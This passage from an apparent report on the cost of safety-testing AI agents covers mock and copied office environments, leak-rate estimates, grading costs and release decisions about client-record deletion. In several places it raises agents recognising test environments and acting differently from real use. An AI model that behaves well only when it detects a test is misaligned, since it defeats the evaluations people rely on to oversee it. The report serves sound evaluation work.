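| Item | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the company's system | – | $20,000 |
| Mock service and scenario generator | – | $5,000 |
| Paired pilot | 50 pairs | $1,050 |
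| Random scenarios in the mock service | 5,000 | $5,000 |
| Scenarios with leaks, rerun in the copy | about 150 | $3,000 |
| Random sample of passes, rerun in the copy | 300 | $6,000 |
| Reserve | – | $9,950 |

This plan produces an estimate of the leak rate and a list of leaks to fix. The reserve is a fifth of the budget. It pays for replacement runs if the evaluator finds a fault in an environment, as Voroshilov did after dozens of runs, and for extra runs if the first result is too close to 2%.

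### Using the reserve and reporting the result

Suppose the assistant leaks data in 150 of the 5,000 runs in the mock service. When the evaluator reruns those 150 scenarios in the copy, 30 leaks recur. One of the 300 sampled passes also leaks data in the copy. The estimated leak rate is

30/5,000 + 0.97 × 1/300 ≈ 0.9%

The factor 0.97 is the share of scenarios that passed in the mock service. The upper limit is high, at about 2.3%, because the one leak that the mock service missed makes up a third of the estimate. This limit comes from an interval for weighted counts and allows for the two checks of the results that the evaluator planned from the start.

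Because 2.3% is above the threshold, the evaluator spends $6,000 of the reserve on 300 more passes. None of them leaks data, so the estimate falls to about 0.8% and the upper limit to 1.5%. The company can now drop the check if the copy is accurate enough.

| Environment | Scenarios | Runs | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock service | Random | 5,000 | 150 (3%) |
| Copy | Leaked in the mock service | 150 | 30 (20%) |
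| Copy | Passed in the mock service | 600 | 1 (0.2%) |

The report should give these results separately. From the combined estimate alone, readers could not tell how much it depends on one leak, and they might mistake 30 leaks in 150 runs for a leak rate of 20%. The report should also list the features that neither environment reproduces well, such as real clients. If leaks were a third more common in real use than in the copy, the upper limit would reach 2%. The company could check whether they are more common by keeping the approval step for another month and counting the drafts that staff stop.

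Together with the pilot and all the later runs, the mock service cost $26,050, which would have paid for about 1,300 random runs in the copy. Those runs would have produced about ten leaks and an upper limit of around 1.4%, so the mock service did not improve the estimate. It did produce 31 confirmed leaks instead of about ten. It will also be more useful for the company's next model, since the company will not have to build it again.

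### Set-up costs and reuse

In the opening comparison of a 2% and a 3% failure rate, the accurate environment gave the better estimate when the budget exceeded about 3,630 units, not counting set-up. If the accurate environment costs 2,000 units to build, the break-even budget rises to about 5,730. Sharing the environment between several models lowers the break-even budget.

| Models sharing the environment | Set-up cost per model (units) | Break-even budget per model (units) |
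|---|---|---|
| One | 2,000 | 5,730 |
| Two | 1,000 | 4,690 |
| Five | 400 | 4,060 |

For an expensive environment, the set-up cost makes up most of the break-even budget. If set-up cost 20,000 units, the break-even budget for a single model would be about 23,900 units.

Sometimes a single test is enough to make up for the time spent on set-up. *SAVME* runs every scenario in two simulators while it learns which settings to use, but after 50 to 80 minutes it had still found more failures than random testing in the accurate simulator. Other research groups can also reuse an environment. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reused an existing simulated software company, with its project-management, code, chat and file-sharing services, to test agents with a much larger set of tools.

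But an environment loses value if models learn to recognise it. If that happens after two models, a developer who planned to spread the cost over five will have paid 1,000 units per model instead of 400. The risk is greatest when the environment is public or when developers also use it for training. For an article published by the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed people who build or buy training environments. One employee of a company that builds them estimated that requests for training were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. Two founders said exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones, which suggests what a private test environment might cost.

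An evaluator can keep the software and replace its contents. *Tev* (2026) describes programs that generate a new environment from each random seed. Generation takes a median of 30 seconds of processor time and requires no calls to a language model. New names and files would stop an agent from relying on remembered answers, but it might still recognise the tools or the style of the tasks. The evaluator should therefore measure how easily each new model can tell the environment from real use, and include the cost of refreshing the environment in the cost of reusing it.

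### What evaluations cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. That paid for 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. The price depends heavily on the task and the model. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, calculated costs per task from the same leaderboard:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Median cost per task | Highest cost per task |
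|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | $0.44 | $3.61 |
| GAIA | General assistance | $0.85 | $17.14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | $3.26 | $32.00 |

Costs outside this range are also common. *EnactToM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reason about what others know, reports between $0.002 and $0.26 per run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of model calls at $400 for one attempt to reproduce a machine-learning paper in the benchmark PaperBench. It also estimates that running the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times to measure reliability would raise the cost from $40,000 to $320,000.

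These prices soon go out of date because running a model of a given ability gets cheaper, but evaluators can rarely wait for prices to fall before a release. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities could cost millions of dollars a year.

Building environments mostly takes people's time. Nine students spent about 1,800 hours, or nearly five hours per task, on the 369 tasks in *OSWorld* (2024), the predecessor of *OSWorld 2.0*. Setting up a task took about one hour, and writing and checking the program that scores it took about two. Tasks that involved several applications took roughly three times as long as those with one. *TheMCPCompany* reused the simulated software company from *TheAgentCompany* (2024), which took 20 people about 3,000 hours for 175 tasks, or about 17 hours per task.

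Commercial prices vary just as widely. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for a copy of a website and about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, but one copied office application can support hundreds of them.

### Labour, computing or grading?

For a new, realistic environment, skilled labour is usually the scarcest resource. At an assumed $50 an hour, the 3,000 hours spent building *TheAgentCompany* would cost $150,000. Running all 175 tasks with the best model tested cost about $735, so building the benchmark would cost as much as about 200 complete runs.

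Much of that labour goes into checking. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find, but that managing them and controlling quality are hard. A researcher at an AI company complained that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful. In a safety test, such bugs could produce false failures or prevent real ones, so an evaluator who saves money on checking may have to discard the runs.

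Automation has made tasks much cheaper to produce. *EnactToM* used a language model to generate candidate tasks. This cost $0.74 per accepted task, or $9.70 including filtering, which rejected most candidates. *WebAnything* (2026) builds copies of websites automatically, at an average recorded model cost of $2.63 per site. That figure leaves out some model calls and the cost of running browsers, and only 59 of the 85 sites in the set had a record of passing its checks.

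Even with automation, people are still needed where realism matters most. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that tasks proposed by a language model had unrealistic files, strung unrelated steps together and were often easy to cheat. The model was therefore used only for ideas, and about 90% of the final tasks came from the team's own brainstorming and trained annotators.

Computing becomes the main cost once the environment exists and the evaluator needs many long runs. In the company's test, building the two environments takes half the budget. If the company tested a second model in the same environments, it would spend nearly all the money on runs.

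Grading is cheap when a program can check the outcome, such as whether an email reached the wrong address. It can cost more than the runs when a person or an AI model has to judge a long transcript. For PaperBench, grading costs from $66 to about $830 per paper depending on the AI judge, compared with $400 for the attempt itself. Human grading takes even more effort. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), people spent 5 to 20 hours labelling an agent's steps in one task, which would cost $250 to $1,000 at $50 an hour. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of AI judges, people spent four hours designing each task and recording an example, and another 1.7 hours on a first review.

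Few teams can afford to have people read every transcript. An evaluator can have a program or model grade all the runs, then ask people to check every reported failure and a random sample of passes. The sample matters because automatic graders miss some failures. *SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests agents in real applications without human help. It found 164 genuine bugs, reported 15 false ones and missed 26 that human reviewers noticed in the same runs. A grader that misses one failure in seven makes the estimated failure rate about 14% too low.

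### A release decision about a catastrophic failure

Suppose the office assistant could also permanently delete the company's client records, and the company would accept this in at most 1 task in 100,000. Showing directly that the assistant meets this limit would take 300,000 random runs without a deletion, which would cost $6 million in the copy. The same number of runs in the mock service would cost $300,000 but could rule out only deletions that the mock service can reproduce.

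The evaluator should spend the money on the situations that could lead to a deletion. Suppose one task in 10,000 asks the assistant to free up storage when it has permission to delete client records. A thousand runs of such tasks in the copy would cost $20,000. If none ends in a deletion, the rate in this situation is below 0.3%, so the situation accounts for fewer than 3 deletions per 10 million tasks overall.

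This result assumes that the evaluator knows how often the situation arises, that there is no other route to a deletion, and that the assistant does not recognise the test. More runs of the same situation would not resolve doubts about any of these assumptions, so the rest of the budget should pay for a more accurate copy and for people to look for other routes. The company should also keep backups and remove the assistant's permission to delete records, which would reduce the harm even if the test missed something. A single confirmed deletion would be enough reason to stop the release, and the evaluator could then stop estimating the rate.

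### A comparison of two models

If the company only wants to choose between two models, the evaluator can do most of the testing in the mock service. Suppose one model leaks data in 3% of its runs there and the other in 2%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results. To detect this gap, the evaluator would need to run both models on about 1,950 scenarios, which would cost $3,900. Detecting a gap of the same size in the copy would cost $78,000.

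The models would get different results in about 49 of those scenarios. Running both models on these 49 in the copy would cost another $1,960 and show whether the differences persist. The evaluator should also run both models there on some scenarios that involve old files or near matches, because one model may handle these much worse than the other, and the mock service would not show the difference.

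Methods that make ordinary benchmarks cheaper are less suitable for safety tests. Ndzomga kept only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking of agents, but it did not reliably predict their scores. When failures are rare, few scenarios fall in the 30% to 70% range. Ndzomga had to exclude even one ordinary benchmark from the main results because only four of its tasks fell in that range.

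*EarlyEval* (2026) saves money by predicting the outcome of a run and stopping it early, and it largely preserved success rates and rankings on three benchmarks. But an assistant may behave well until it sends the last email, so an evaluator who stops runs early could miss the leak.

### An early search for flaws

Early in development, the company does not need a failure rate, because the assistant will change before release. It can postpone building the copy and spend a few thousand dollars on varied scenarios in the mock service, or on tools imitated by a language model, which take minutes to set up. Developers can then check the most serious failures by hand. Such a search can be cheap. The 99 tests by Ahmed and colleagues' system cost about $71, or 43 cents per genuine bug, though most of the bugs were ordinary faults rather than dangerous behaviour.

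The evaluator can start with random scenarios, then choose later ones that seem most informative. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm this way, varying the position of an object, the height of the table and the camera angle. After 30 random trials, they used a statistical model to pick each new trial that would reveal the most about where the robot would do badly. This method typically matched the accuracy of 100 random trials with 20 to 40 fewer trials. For the office assistant, the evaluator might vary the number of people with similar names, the age of the files and how hard the client presses for information.

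The search can stop when new runs mostly repeat known faults. The evaluator should keep the scenarios that caused failures and rerun them on later versions, but leave them out of the random sample used to estimate the leak rate before release. Developers will have fixed those faults, so including the scenarios could make the assistant look safer than it is.
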